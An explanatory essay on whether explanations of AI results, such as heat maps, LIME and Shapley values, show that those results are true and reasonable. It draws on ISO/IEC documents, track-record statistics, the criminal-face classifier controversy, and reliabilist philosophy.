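# Can explanations of AI decisions show that the results are true and reasonable?

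## Decide what the explanation is supposed to show

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the part of AI research and engineering that tries to make the workings and results of AI systems understandable to people. Most of it concerns machine learning, where developers have a computer derive a system's rules from data instead of writing the rules themselves. Doctors, judges and lenders use such systems for diagnoses, bail decisions and loans, and the result often comes with an explanation. Whoever receives the result must decide whether to believe it and whether to accept what somebody proposes to do about it. How far an explanation helps with either decision depends on what it explains.

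Suppose a hospital runs a chest X-ray through an AI system and gets back the label "diseased", a score of 0.93 and a heat map, which is a copy of the X-ray coloured to mark the areas that contributed most to the score. A patch at the base of the left lung is red. The doctor could conclude that this patch raised the score, that the tissue there is diseased, or that she ought to treat the patient. The heat map is calculated from the system, so on its own it could establish at most the first of these, and even that needs checking. The doctor may well look at the patch and see the disease herself. She then has good evidence for the diagnosis, but it comes from her own reading of the X-ray, and the heat map only showed her where to look.

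### What a trained model is, and why people explain it afterwards

*Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), published by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC), defines a model as a physical, mathematical or logical representation of some thing or process. The hospital system's model is a very long mathematical formula that takes in the brightness of every pixel and produces a number between 0 and 1. We can write it as s = f(x, θ), where x is the X-ray, s is the score, and θ stands for the parameters, the adjustable numbers in the formula, possibly millions of them.

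Developers begin with more or less arbitrary parameters. They feed in an X-ray that somebody has already labelled as diseased or healthy, compare the score with the label, and shift each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many passes over many thousands of X-rays, the scores match the labels most of the time, and the developers freeze the parameters to get a trained model. Nobody writes a rule about what a diseased lung looks like. This type of model is a neural network, and *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) lists forming internal rules from data, without explicit programming, among the key characteristics of neural networks.

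Training moves the model's score towards the label on each X-ray, but that label can be wrong about whether the patient has the disease. Engineers call these labels "ground truth", though ISO/IEC warns in a note on the term that they need not match the real world. If the radiologists who labelled the X-rays missed a certain kind of early tumour, the model will tend to miss it too, and those misses will count as correct answers when the model is tested against the same radiologists' labels.

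Anyone with the parameter file could in principle work through the formula and still not know why this X-ray scored 0.93. People call such a model a black box, which can mean two things. ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) distinguishes a closed box, from which outsiders can obtain only the outputs, from an opaque box, which does not hold its criteria in an intelligible form. A supplier can open a closed box by handing over its files, but the hospital would then have an opaque box because, according to the committee, a structure of millions of parameters is not usually intelligible. A scoring sheet that adds two points for fever and three for low blood oxygen is neither closed nor opaque.

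The usual remedy for an opaque model is a post-hoc explanation, which people produce by analysing the model after training it. The heat map is a common type of post-hoc explanation called a feature attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to the result. One way to compute it is to cover a small square of the X-ray, run the model again, record how far the score falls, and repeat for every square. The heat map is also "local", meaning that it explains a single result, whereas a "global" explanation describes how the model behaves in general. ISO/IEC cautions that the features a model works on may differ from the inputs the user supplied, because software may process the data in several stages first. For example, the system may have shrunk and cropped the X-ray before the model received it, then stretched the heat map back over the original.

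### The aim and the three modes of explanation

ISO/IEC's technical report TR 24028, *Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020), gives an ambitious official statement of what explanations are for. Clause 9.3.2 starts from the idea that anyone who explains something is trying to communicate understanding. Under this clause, explainable AI systems would aim to give an understanding of the "processes contributing to the truth, accuracy and reasonableness" of their results, and this understanding should go "beyond the inductive observation that the systems seem to work". The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Overview of Trustworthiness in Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

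An inductive observation is a generalisation from cases. If the model agreed with the labels on 940 of 1,000 test X-rays, we can infer that it will probably be right about the next one, if that X-ray is like the others. This inference uses no information about how the model works, and the committee wanted explanations to add to it.

What they wanted to add is understanding of what makes results true, which is easy to confuse with proof that the results are true. The difference comes out when a result is wrong. Suppose the patient with the score of 0.93 is healthy. Analysts can still explain how the model arrived at the score, in as much detail as before, but no process contributed to the truth of the result, because the result is false. So either the doctor has some separate ground for thinking the result true, or the explanation has to bring such a ground with it. It also matters that the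 three nouns, on their ordinary meanings, apply to different things. A single diagnosis is true or false. Accuracy is usually a rate over many diagnoses. Reasonableness belongs to what people do with a diagnosis, or to the grounds on which they offer it. It would be surprising if one kind of explanation covered all of that, and the committee does not suppose that one does. It names three modes of explanation, according to what people are looking for:

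- causal: how the system arrived at the result;
- epistemic: the knowledge on which the result rests;
- justificatory: the grounds on which somebody offers the result as valid.

Under clause 9.3.5, a causal explanation traces how the system turns the features of the input into the result. It can do this at several levels, and the committee mentions the shape of an object, the value of a vector and the state of charge in a processor register. Each could be part of a correct causal explanation of the result for the same X-ray, though a doctor could use the shape at most. A causal explanation can also let people work out how the result would change if the input did, as the exercise with the covered squares does crudely.

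An epistemic explanation is meant to give the reason a result is true. The committee says it describes "the features of the world which the system is about", not the system itself. For the X-ray, it would leave out the model and explain that infection inflames the lung tissue and fluid fills the air sacs. Fluid absorbs more X-rays than air does, so the area comes out white, and this patient has such a white area and a fever.

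Many XAI methods, including heat maps and other attribution scores, describe a model, so by the committee's own definition they are not epistemic explanations, however good they are. They may still tell us something about the world indirectly, because a model that predicts disease well may have picked up something real about disease. Among the people who want explanations, ISO/IEC's 2025 specification lists a biologist who could discover new causes of known illnesses through "explainable" analysis of health data. But the model gives her only a candidate cause, and she needs experiments or studies of patients to find out whether it is a real one. Similarly, a heat map supports a belief about the lung only if other evidence shows that the pattern it marks occurs with the disease, and continues to do so in other hospitals.

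The epistemic mode is also the least settled of the three. Its clause is headed "How we know it functions", which suggests test results and other evidence that the system works, but the text underneath concerns why a result is true. Explaining why something is true is different from giving a reason to believe it. A laboratory culture can establish that a patient has bacterial pneumonia without explaining how she caught it. The textbook account of how pneumonia whitens an X-ray is correct whether or not this patient has pneumonia. Someone deciding whether to believe a diagnosis first needs a reason to believe it, and an explanation of why it is true helps mainly when they can check its steps against the patient.

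A justificatory explanation includes the system's social context. The committee expects it to give the principles, facts and standards that support a decision, and regards it as incomplete without facts about the institution, such as regulations and organisational processes. In the hospital, these might include the guideline that a score above some threshold leads to a further scan, the rule that a doctor must confirm the finding, and the patient's right to refuse. Because a justificatory explanation argues for the result, people can dispute it, and the committee wants the result to stay open to reassessment when they do.

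*Modelling GDPR-Compliant Explanations for Trustworthy AI* (2021), a paper on explanations that comply with the European Union's data protection law, has a similar list, which mainly divides explanations into causal and non-causal. Justificatory explanations, which give the reasons why a decision is good, are non-causal. They include deontic explanations, which appeal to permissions, obligations and prohibitions. The list is open-ended, but it has no separate entry for explanations of why a result is true, so a reader who starts from it could easily suppose that an explanation must either describe the machine or defend the decision.

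### The credit example

In an example in the Bureau of Indian Standards text of clause 9.3.5, an algorithm decides on a loan, and an analysis finds that the applicant's gender has a high "saliency", or attribution score. The committee calls this a partial causal explanation. It does not show what functional role gender plays in creditworthiness, or by what standards a lender could validly base a decision on gender.

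Suppose the lender approves applications that score 0.50 or more, and a woman's application scores 0.41. Analysts change the gender field to "male", leave everything else alone, and the score rises to 0.56. They now know that the field made the difference between refusal and approval in this case. One reason the explanation is still partial is that it doesn't show how gender combined with the rest of the application. Being female might count against every woman, or only against women under thirty with short careers.

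They also don't know whether gender has anything to do with repaying loans. Perhaps women in the lender's records earned less and the model lacked good income data, so gender served as a proxy for income. Perhaps the lender's staff used to give women worse terms, and those terms led to the defaults. Or perhaps the records contained so few women that a handful of bad loans shifted the model's parameters. Any of these could produce the same change from 0.41 to 0.56. Somebody has to study borrowers to tell these possibilities apart, because further analysis of the model can't do so.

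Even if a careful study found that gender predicts repayment, a law against sex discrimination or the lender's own policy could forbid the lender to use it, however well it predicts. Conversely, a lender who follows every rule but refuses someone who would have repaid has acted reasonably on a false prediction.

The committee argues that an organisation can produce a causal explanation without producing the other two. The converse is also true. A loan officer can defend a refusal by pointing to a published income requirement without knowing how the model reached its score. A low attribution score for gender would not rule out discrimination by the lender, because the model may have used part-time work and career gaps, which carry some of the same information.

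### What kind of documents these are

A hospital or a bank can ignore clause 9.3.2 without breaking any rule, because TR 24028 is a Technical Report, a type of ISO document that provides information and sets no requirements. According to ISO/IEC's catalogue, it surveys topics related to trustworthiness but does not specify levels of trustworthiness. The key sentence of the clause uses the wording "would aim to", which a supplier can neither pass nor fail. A hospital should therefore give little weight to a brochure that describes a product as "explainable in line with ISO/IEC 24028". India adopted the text under the title of an Indian Standard but did not change its content.

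In the transparency clause of the Bureau of Indian Standards text, the committee also says that how explainable a system is may not correspond strictly to how much people trust it, and treats explanations as evidence that helps people form a judgement. The report's criteria for the quality of an explanation concern how the explanation behaves when the input or the model changes, so an explanation of a false result could meet all of them. The committee thinks that how much explanation a system needs depends on the case, particularly on whether results affect people's welfare and how serious a failure would be.

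ISO published the report in May 2020, so the committee wrote its three modes before ChatGPT and the other assistants that write out reasons for their own answers. The catalogue shows no later edition. The committee has since returned to the subject twice in other documents, with definitions that differ from the report's and from each other.

### Two later definitions of explainability

ISO/IEC 22989, the 2022 terminology standard, is a full International Standard, which ranks above a technical report. *Explainability of artificial intelligence systems*, a page from the research arm of the French telecoms company Orange, quotes the standard's definition of explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a form that humans can understand. This definition covers only the causal mode and leaves out truth, accuracy and reasonableness. ITI (2022), a trade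 association of technology companies, uses the same definition in its policy guidance and says that an explanation tells people why the system made its decision but does not argue that the decision was the best available. A lender who reports the high score for gender in words that the applicant can follow has largely satisfied this definition.

The 2025 specification ISO/IEC TS 6254, which offers guidance on methods, defines explainability more broadly, as what enables a given audience to understand the reasons for a system's behaviour. It divides reasons into two kinds. A "rationale" is the information, or the analysis of it, on which the system based its decision. A rationale for a single decision identifies causes that actually affected that decision. A "justification" is information sufficient for choosing that decision over the alternatives, whether or not it affected the system. An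 "explanation" expresses either one in a way that humans can understand.

So excellent reasons still count as an explanation even if they played no part in the result. For example, the hospital's system might print "Opacity at the base of the left lung, consistent with pneumonia" under the X-ray. If the opacity raised the score, the line is a rationale. But the model may have reacted to a metal marker that technicians on one ward place on their films, and a separate program may have written the line after processing the picture. In that case the line is a justification in the 2025 sense but not a rationale, and readers can't tell this from the wording.

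Which of the two the doctor needs depends on what she wants to know. If she checks the film and the opacity is there, the line gives her a decent reason to believe this diagnosis, even though the model never used it. A correct report that the model used the metal marker would give her no such reason, but it would be far more useful for deciding whether to rely on the system next week, when the same ward sends an X-ray with the marker but without the disease. A justification can support one result, but people need the system's rationale or its track record to judge how it will do on other patients.

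The specification does not require a supplier to choose the rationale. One of its listed goals is to ensure that a system made its decision for the right reasons, and only a rationale can meet that goal. Another is to strengthen confidence in the system, which a persuasive justification might achieve whether or not the system deserves it. In clause 6.1, ISO/IEC also accepts that an explanation for an end user may concentrate on things the user can understand and control, even if this makes it less faithful to the system's inner workings. That is reasonable for a loan applicant who wants to know what to change before applying again, but not for one who suspects discrimination, because a faithful account might begin with a feature she cannot change. The committee was aware of the danger of excessive persuasion. The ISO/IEC draft of March 2025, which has the same definitions of rationale and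 justification, includes a section on it in its annex of concerns.

These documents even use the word "decision" differently. In the 2025 specification, a decision is whatever the system produces to fulfil its task, so an output of "diseased" counts as a decision before any doctor has made one. In the 2022 standard, the system's primary output is a "prediction", and decisions and actions may follow it. "Result" is a safer word for what the system produces for one input, because it leaves open whether anyone has made a decision.

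### Two meanings of justification, and the evidence for each claim

"Justification" is more confusing because these sources use it in three senses. In the 2020 report, epistemic justification concerns why a result is true, while a justificatory explanation is an argument, based on principles and standards, that a decision is fair and valid. In the 2025 specification, a justification is anything sufficient for picking one outcome over the others. A bank that says its system "provides a justification for every refusal" could mean any of these, so the applicant should ask which.

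Someone who has to decide what to believe and what to accept needs only two terms. *Epistemic justification* means good grounds for believing that a result is true. *Normative justification* means good grounds, under laws, rules or ethical standards, for treating a decision as reasonable. The 2025 sense doesn't need its own term, because a reason that the model never used may still supply epistemic justification, but only if it is true and bears on the case, as the opacity does, or normative justification, but only if it meets the rules that apply. A *faithful* explanation correctly describes how the model produced its result, even if the model is wrong or a lender has no right to use it.

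The evidence to ask for depends on the claim in doubt:

| Claim someone may want established | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The system is usually right about cases like this one | Results on cases that were not used in training, with trustworthy answers and similar patients or applicants |
| The explanation describes how the model produced this result | Experiments on the model, such as changing the parts of the input that the explanation marks |
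| The pattern the model used is a real sign of the disease, or of the ability to repay | Knowledge and data about patients or borrowers, from outside the model |
| This particular result is true | A check of the case itself, such as a laboratory test or a second reading by someone who has not seen the result |
| The explanation helps people notice wrong results | Trials in which people judge right and wrong results, with and without the explanation |
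| The decision is reasonable | The laws, rules and standards that apply, and facts about how the institution followed them |

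## Establish how much the track record already shows

A hospital can use test results to put an upper limit on its X-ray system's error rate. Suppose it tries the system on 300 patients whose true diagnoses it knows, and every result is right. The system may still err on other patients. If its true error rate is p, the chance of 300 right results in a row is (1 − p)^300, provided the cases are independent, so that an error on one doesn't make an error on another more likely. For an error rate of 1%, that chance is about 0.05, or one in twenty, and for a higher error rate it is smaller. Statisticians therefore give about 1% as the 95% upper limit on the error rate.

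For n cases without an error, the limit is roughly 3/n. The 3 comes from setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons, some of whom were claiming series of operations with no deaths or complications. They credit it to the statistician Hanley and apply it when n is above 30.

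Under the rule, a supplier who wants to show an error rate below 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 cases without an error. The cases must also be independent. If the 300 X-rays came from 30 patients, ten each, and the model tends to get all of a patient's X-rays right or all of them wrong, the hospital has closer to 30 cases and a limit near 10%. The limit is also higher for any subgroup, because it contains fewer cases. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety evidence, applies the rule to age and gender subgroups. If the X-rays instead came from 300 patients and only 40 were children, the test can't rule out an error rate of about 7% in children.

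### What a single flag is worth

An overall accuracy figure can be correct and still mislead a doctor about an individual result. Suppose 100 of 1,000 scans show disease, and the system finds 90 of these but wrongly flags 90 of the 900 healthy ones. It is right about 90% of the scans, but only half of the scans it flags show disease.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased | 90 | 10 | 100 |
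| Healthy | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

The system is right on 900 of 1,000 scans, so it is 90% accurate. But only 90 of its 180 flags are right, so a flagged patient is as likely to be healthy as sick. A flag is still good evidence, because it raises the probability of disease from 10% to 50%. Patients whose scans aren't flagged are healthy about 99% of the time.

Suppose the hospital now uses the system for screening, where only 10 people in 1,000 have the disease, and it performs exactly as before. It will find 9 of the 10 and wrongly flag 99 of the 990 healthy people. Accuracy stays at 90%, but only 9 of the 108 flags are right, or about 8%. Labelling all of the first 1,000 scans "healthy" would also have been 90% accurate. So the doctor should ask how often each type of result was right among patients for whom the disease is about as common as it is among her own.

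### What the inference takes for granted

A doctor who applies any of these figures to the next patient has to assume that future cases will resemble the tested ones. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, 2026) discusses an imagined system that has learned to recognise COVID-19 from symptoms such as cough, fever and loss of smell. The virus mutates, and a few years later those symptoms are less common among infected people, so the unchanged model does worse than its record. People could have predicted this only if they knew that the model relied on those symptoms. An explanation can therefore be useful even to someone who relies entirely on the record, because it may help them foresee when the record is about to go out of date.

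Nature has similar cases. Dragonflies find water by the way it polarises light, which works well where there are no oil pools. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) notes that oil polarises light even more strongly than water, so the insects land in it and get stuck.

The labels also have to be correct, and they have to record the outcome that the score is supposed to predict. COMPAS is a risk score that informs decisions about releasing prisoners in the United States. Smart and colleagues note that it is more accurately described as predicting whether the police will arrest a prisoner again, though people take it to predict whether he will commit another crime. Even a perfect record of predicting arrests would not show how well the score predicts crimes, since some offenders are never caught and some people who are arrested are innocent.

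A system's track record in one place may not hold in another. *Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which advised on cancer diagnosis and treatment. Durán describes it as successful in the United States, but notes that reporters found many of the claims made for it inflated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the local clinicians' best diagnosis. Durán concludes that some systems are only "locally reliable". However, the comparison used local doctors as the standard, so some of the mismatch may reflect different medical habits rather than errors.

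The last assumption is that this patient belongs to the group on which the hospital tested the system. Every patient belongs to many groups, though, and the system's record may differ from one group to another.

### The classifier of "criminal" faces

*Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (Wu and Zhang, 2016) contains an original study and a later reply to critics. In the study, Wu and Zhang trained four classifiers to tell "criminals" from "non-criminals" by the face alone, using 1,856 ID photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55 without facial hair or scars. The best classifier, a neural network, classified 89.51% of the photographs correctly. Always answering "non-criminal" would have scored 61%, because 1,126 of the photographs had that label.

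They also reported an AUC, or area under the curve, of 0.954. This means that in about 95% of random pairs with one photograph from each class, the network gives the "criminal" photograph the higher score. Durán mistakenly takes it to mean that the network was right about 95% of the time. The AUC measures only how well the network ranks the photographs, and the share of right answers also depends on where somebody sets the threshold and how many people of each class there are.

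Wu and Zhang worked out for themselves what a positive result would mean on the street. They took a detection rate of 89%, a false alarm rate of 7% and a Chinese crime rate of 0.36%:

0.89 × 0.0036 / (0.89 × 0.0036 + 0.07 × 0.9964) ≈ 0.0439

A man the network labelled "criminal" would have a 4.39% chance of being one. Wu and Zhang used this calculation, which works the same way as the one for the flagged scans, to calm their critics. They opposed any practical use of the classifier.

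Even the 4.39% depends on the assumption that the network had learned something about criminals. Wu and Zhang tested for other possibilities. When they shuffled the labels at random and trained the network again, accuracy fell to 48%, no better than chance. They concluded that the network had not merely memorised its examples and that the two sets of photographs really were separable. That is reasonable, but the sets could be separable because the photographs came from different sources, not because criminals look different. Shuffling the labels breaks their link with both source and crime, so the test could not distinguish between these explanations. Wu and Zhang also added enough visual noise to drown out traces of particular cameras. Accuracy fell to about 77%, so cameras are unlikely to explain the whole result, but this sort of noise does not remove differences in expression or social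 background.

The criminal and non-criminal photographs did come from different places. Wu and Zhang collected the non-criminal ones from the internet, and most were portraits that organisations such as estate agencies and law firms had commissioned for their websites. The criminal ones came from police. Of these, 330 were published pictures of wanted suspects, and a city police department supplied the rest in confidence.

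Wu and Zhang even had an explanation of sorts. They found that the two sets of faces differed around the eyes and mouth, and that the angle between the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth was on average 19.6% smaller in the criminal set. Critics suspected that the classifier was detecting smiles, which widen the mouth. Wu and Zhang answered that they had controlled for smiling but not for fainter expressions, and that Chinese students and colleagues found the typical non-criminal faces somewhat more relaxed. They also had no data on social status, and guessed that accuracy would drop if they could control for it. So the explanation may well have been right about how the two sets of pictures differed, but the men in one set may simply have been more at ease in front of the camera.

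Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, showed how easily such a result can arise. They took 1,721 police mugshots from one public collection and 1,721 ordinary faces from another, and trained a simple classifier on 60% of them. It was 95.86% accurate on the remaining 40%. Then they ran it on 689 portraits from a third collection, in which they expected hardly anyone to have a conviction, and it labelled 63% of them "criminal". The classifier had learned to tell the first two collections apart. A pattern that predicts the label in the data at hand but has no stable link to what people want to detect is called a shortcut.

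Their demonstration copied the design of a different study, by Hashemi and Hall, which reported 97% accuracy. It doesn't prove that Wu and Zhang's network did the same thing, but it shows that high accuracy on photographs from separate sources is very weak evidence about faces. Bowyer and colleagues want journals to reject any study in which each label comes entirely from its own source. They suggest more convincing designs, such as comparing identical twins when only one has a criminal record, or pairs of similar-looking people cropped from the same group photograph.

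They also doubt that correct labels could exist. Whether someone counts as a criminal can depend on which American state he smoked marijuana in, and a change in the law can change that label without changing his face. Wu and Zhang conceded that treating court convictions as ground truth was a serious oversight. Ten times as many photographs from the same sources would have narrowed the margin of error around 89.51% without fixing any of these problems.

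### Reliabilism

Some philosophers think a belief can be justified without any explanation of the method behind it. According to *process reliabilism*, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* calls the most common version of reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs. The believer doesn't have to know how the process works. For example, most of us trust our eyes without being able to say how vision works.

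Smart and colleagues use an example from the philosopher Richard Feldman, in which a novice and an expert birdwatcher both correctly identify a pink-spotted flycatcher. The novice guessed, so only the expert's belief is justified, even though she could not describe how she recognised the bird. The same would apply to a neural network that identifies birds correctly at a very high rate. Smart and colleagues believe that people who act on opaque models have already adopted reliabilism, whether they know it or not, and that demands for explanation are probably misplaced if the only aim is to justify belief.

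Durán has developed this idea for computers under the name *computational reliabilism*. He contrasts two definitions of when a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output:

- On the transparency view, somebody has to show, directly or indirectly, the path by which the algorithm reached the output, and the person needs reasons to believe that this was the path.
- On the reliabilist view, the output has to come from a reliable algorithmic system, meaning one whose outputs are true most of the time. To achieve this, people must have specified, coded, implemented and maintained the system in line with "reliability indicators".

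He understands "true" loosely, as adequate for the purpose at hand. He also insists that reliability is more than a track record. A system is reliable if it has a propensity to give true outputs across an appropriate range of cases, including cases that nobody has tried yet. The record is evidence of this propensity, and the indicators supply further evidence. He sorts them into three types:

- *Technical performance* covers accuracy, error rates, testing and the handling of data. Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients overdoses, failed here, because its makers had not tested the software thoroughly and its error messages were cryptic.
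- *Computer-based scientific practice* concerns how well the system incorporates established concepts, theories and expert knowledge. BenevolentAI, a system that proposed the arthritis drug baricitinib for COVID-19, used known relationships between genes, diseases and drugs.
- *Social construction of reliability* refers to the scrutiny through which scientists and others come to accept or reject outputs. After the proposal of baricitinib, another researcher warned that it could weaken patients' defences against viruses. The team largely accepted the concern, and further laboratory work supported the drug.

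Durán uses the face classifier to argue for his view. He grants that it performed well technically, but finds it unreliable because its categories had no connection to research on crime. I would not grant that it performed well technically, and his own framework does not require him to.

 His list puts the collection of data under technical performance, and data collection is where the study went wrong.

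He argues against transparency on the grounds that nobody can justify an output by pointing to the same functions that computed it, since that would be circular. This argument works against someone who offers a heat map as proof of a diagnosis, but it works less well against using explanations to test a track record. If an analysis had shown that the face classifier was reacting to signs of where a photograph came from, people would have had a good reason to disregard the 89.51%.

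The line between evidence from inside and outside the algorithm is also less clear than the two definitions suggest, because Durán's indicators include the choice of architecture and the concepts in the code. In *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, Alvarado (2024) lists the indispensability of internal features as one of three major challenges to the theory. Durán leaves open how to rank the indicators and what to do when they conflict. A doctor can use the indicators as a list of questions for the supplier, but she can't get a probability from them.

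### The comparison with medicine

Alex London argued in 2019 that medicine has long relied on methods that nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder, for example, although researchers have not settled how it works. According to Ratti and Zuchowski, London calls medical knowledge "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque". Researchers often establish that a drug is associated with a benefit without much help from theory, and the mechanism may remain unknown. Medicine manages the risks with randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the drug. Machine learning has the same three features, so people could manage its risks in a similar way.

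Ratti and Zuchowski point out that this conclusion does not strictly follow. Experience has shown that trials work for drugs. The similarity between drugs and AI systems gives researchers a reason to try similar procedures, but does not guarantee that they will work as well.

The comparison with drugs also sets a higher standard than an accuracy test. A randomised trial compares what happens to patients who get a drug with what happens to those who don't. An accuracy test, like the one the face classifier passed, only compares a model's outputs with stored labels. A hospital that defends an opaque system by comparing it to lithium should be able to point to a trial in which patients did better when their doctors used the system. It should also check that the supplier hasn't changed the model since the trial, because software, unlike a drug's chemical formula, often changes.

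### Objections to relying on the record

Smart and colleagues accept reliabilism about belief for the sake of argument, but deny that it can justify decisions with serious moral consequences. They argue that such decisions must be open to challenge and that someone must answer for them. A prisoner with a high risk score, for example, cannot tell the model about extenuating circumstances. They therefore want a moral "wrapper" of carefully designed human procedures around the model. A reliabilist can agree with all of this, because it concerns normative justification and does not dispute the claim about belief.

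They also make a point that does affect belief, which is that a score may be right about the re-arrest rate among 10,000 prisoners without explaining why a particular prisoner would be among those arrested. If we know nothing else about him, the group's rate is still a sensible estimate of his risk. But we usually know more, and then we have to decide which group's rate to use.

Suppose the X-ray system was right on 940 of 1,000 test X-rays, or 94%. It was right on 776 of the 800 taken with the hospital's fixed scanner (97%) and 164 of the 200 taken with a portable machine at the bedside (82%). For a bedside patient, 82% is a better guide than 94%. But suppose she is also under five, and the test included only eight bedside X-rays of children that young. The system was right on all eight, but that is still compatible with an error rate of about 31%. The figure for a broad group is precise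 but may not apply to her, and narrowing the group to patients like her leaves too few X-rays for a useful figure.

Philosophers call this the generality problem. Any belief comes from many types of process at once, and these can differ in reliability. In *Complexly Based Beliefs and the Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Baker-Hytch argues that for some beliefs that rest on complex inferences, no choice of type gives the right verdict. Buijsman uses machine learning as an example to study a related question, which range of cases to measure reliability over, because developers have unusually detailed figures on how their algorithms perform. In practice, the doctor can use the narrowest group that has enough test cases and differs from the rest in ways likely to affect the result. She can't judge which differences matter from the track record alone, because she also needs to know something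 about the disease and the model.

The rubber stamp raises a similar difficulty. It is right about 90% of the scans, so a simple reliabilist would have to say that it justifies the belief that a patient is healthy. That belief may be reasonable, but only because most of the patients are healthy, and the stamp gives no further reason to hold it. Measuring accuracy separately for diseased and healthy patients shows the problem, since the stamp misses all 100 cases of disease.

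An error rate also doesn't show how serious the errors are. Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, objected that a system that is nearly always right can still make a few serious errors that are statistically insignificant. A hospital that examines 10,000 patients a year with a 1% error rate gets 100 wrong results, and the rate is the same whether these delay a follow-up appointment or miss a tumour. Durán has replied with additional conditions designed to prevent such errors. Proofs that cover every input of a certain kind, where people can obtain them, would remove the need to rely on samples.

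Finally, the track record may be for the wrong process. The hospital tested the model alone, but its patients get a diagnosis from a doctor who has seen the model's result. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, treat the doctor and the system together as the process whose reliability matters. Such a team achieves "complementarity" on a set of cases if it makes a smaller error than either the human or the AI would alone. For example, a team that errs on 7 cases in 100 achieves it if the doctor alone would err on 12 and the system alone on 10. Ferrario and colleagues count past complementarity as one of several indicators of reliability.

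They acknowledge its limits. People can establish complementarity only once they know the right answers, so the doctor can't use it to decide whether to follow the system today. It is also purely relative. A team that errs on 45 cases in 100 would qualify if its members erred on 46 and 48 alone. Good overall figures can hide a subgroup for which the team does worse, and the improvement may take more of the doctor's time than it is worth. A past success is evidence only for the same task, the same AI system and the same way of consulting it. If the hospital used to have doctors write down their own diagnosis before seeing the score but now shows them the score first, it needs a new test.

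## Check that an explanation is true of the model

A heat map can look convincing without having much to do with the model. It adds to the track record only if it is faithful. To test this we need to know what exactly the heat map claims, which depends on how the software calculated it. LIME and SHAP are two of the most popular methods for feature attributions. (The reasons that a language model writes out need tests of their own.)

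### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. They start from the idea that a complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of one input, much as a short stretch of a curve looks straight. For the chest X-ray, the software would do the following:

1. Divide the X-ray into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
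2. Make thousands of altered copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. Run the model on every copy and record the score.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
5. Fit a linear formula that predicts the scores from which patches are present, using no more than, say, ten patches.
6. Report the coefficient of each patch as its contribution.

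In symbols, LIME looks for the simple formula g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where f is the model, z runs over the altered copies, π(z) is the weight of a copy, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The coefficients describe g exactly. They describe the model only as far as g matches it on inputs close to the original.

Ribeiro and colleagues describe two ways the match can fail. First, patches may be unable to express what the model responds to. For example, a model may label sepia-toned photographs "retro", but no single patch makes a photograph sepia. Second, the model may be so nonlinear, even close to the input, that no linear formula fits. Users can estimate how well g fits by comparing its predictions with the model's actual scores on the altered copies. A supplier who sends a doctor the coefficients should send this estimate too.

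LIME also generates the copies at random. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the weighting made LIME fairly robust to sampling noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that the sampling is one of several sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations. An easy precaution is to run LIME several times and check whether the same patches rank highest each time.

LIME can still reveal problems that don't show up in a model's track record. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94% of the held-out test messages correctly. LIME gave high weights to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". In the training data, "Posting" appeared in 22% of the messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned to use words from message headers, so we shouldn't expect it to be 94% accurate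 on messages from other sources.

### Shapley values

SHAP uses a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players and the model's score as the winnings. Imagine that an analyst reveals the features to the model one at a time, in random order, and notes how much the score changes when she reveals feature i. The Shapley value of i is the average change over all possible orders:

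φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and f(S) is the model's score given only the features in S. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME and five other methods all produce explanations of the same form, in which the contributions of the features add up. Within this form, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The contributions must add up to the difference between the model's score for the input and a base value (local accuracy). A feature that is absent from the input must get zero (missingness). If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its attribution must not fall (consistency).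 Anyone who wants these three conditions has a good reason to use Shapley values, but they may not answer the question a doctor has in mind.

With 20 features there are over a million sets, so software usually estimates the values from a sample. Defining f(S) is harder, because a lending model can't run on an incomplete application. Lundberg and Lee define it as the expected score given the features in S. To simplify the calculation, they let the analyst assume that the features are independent.

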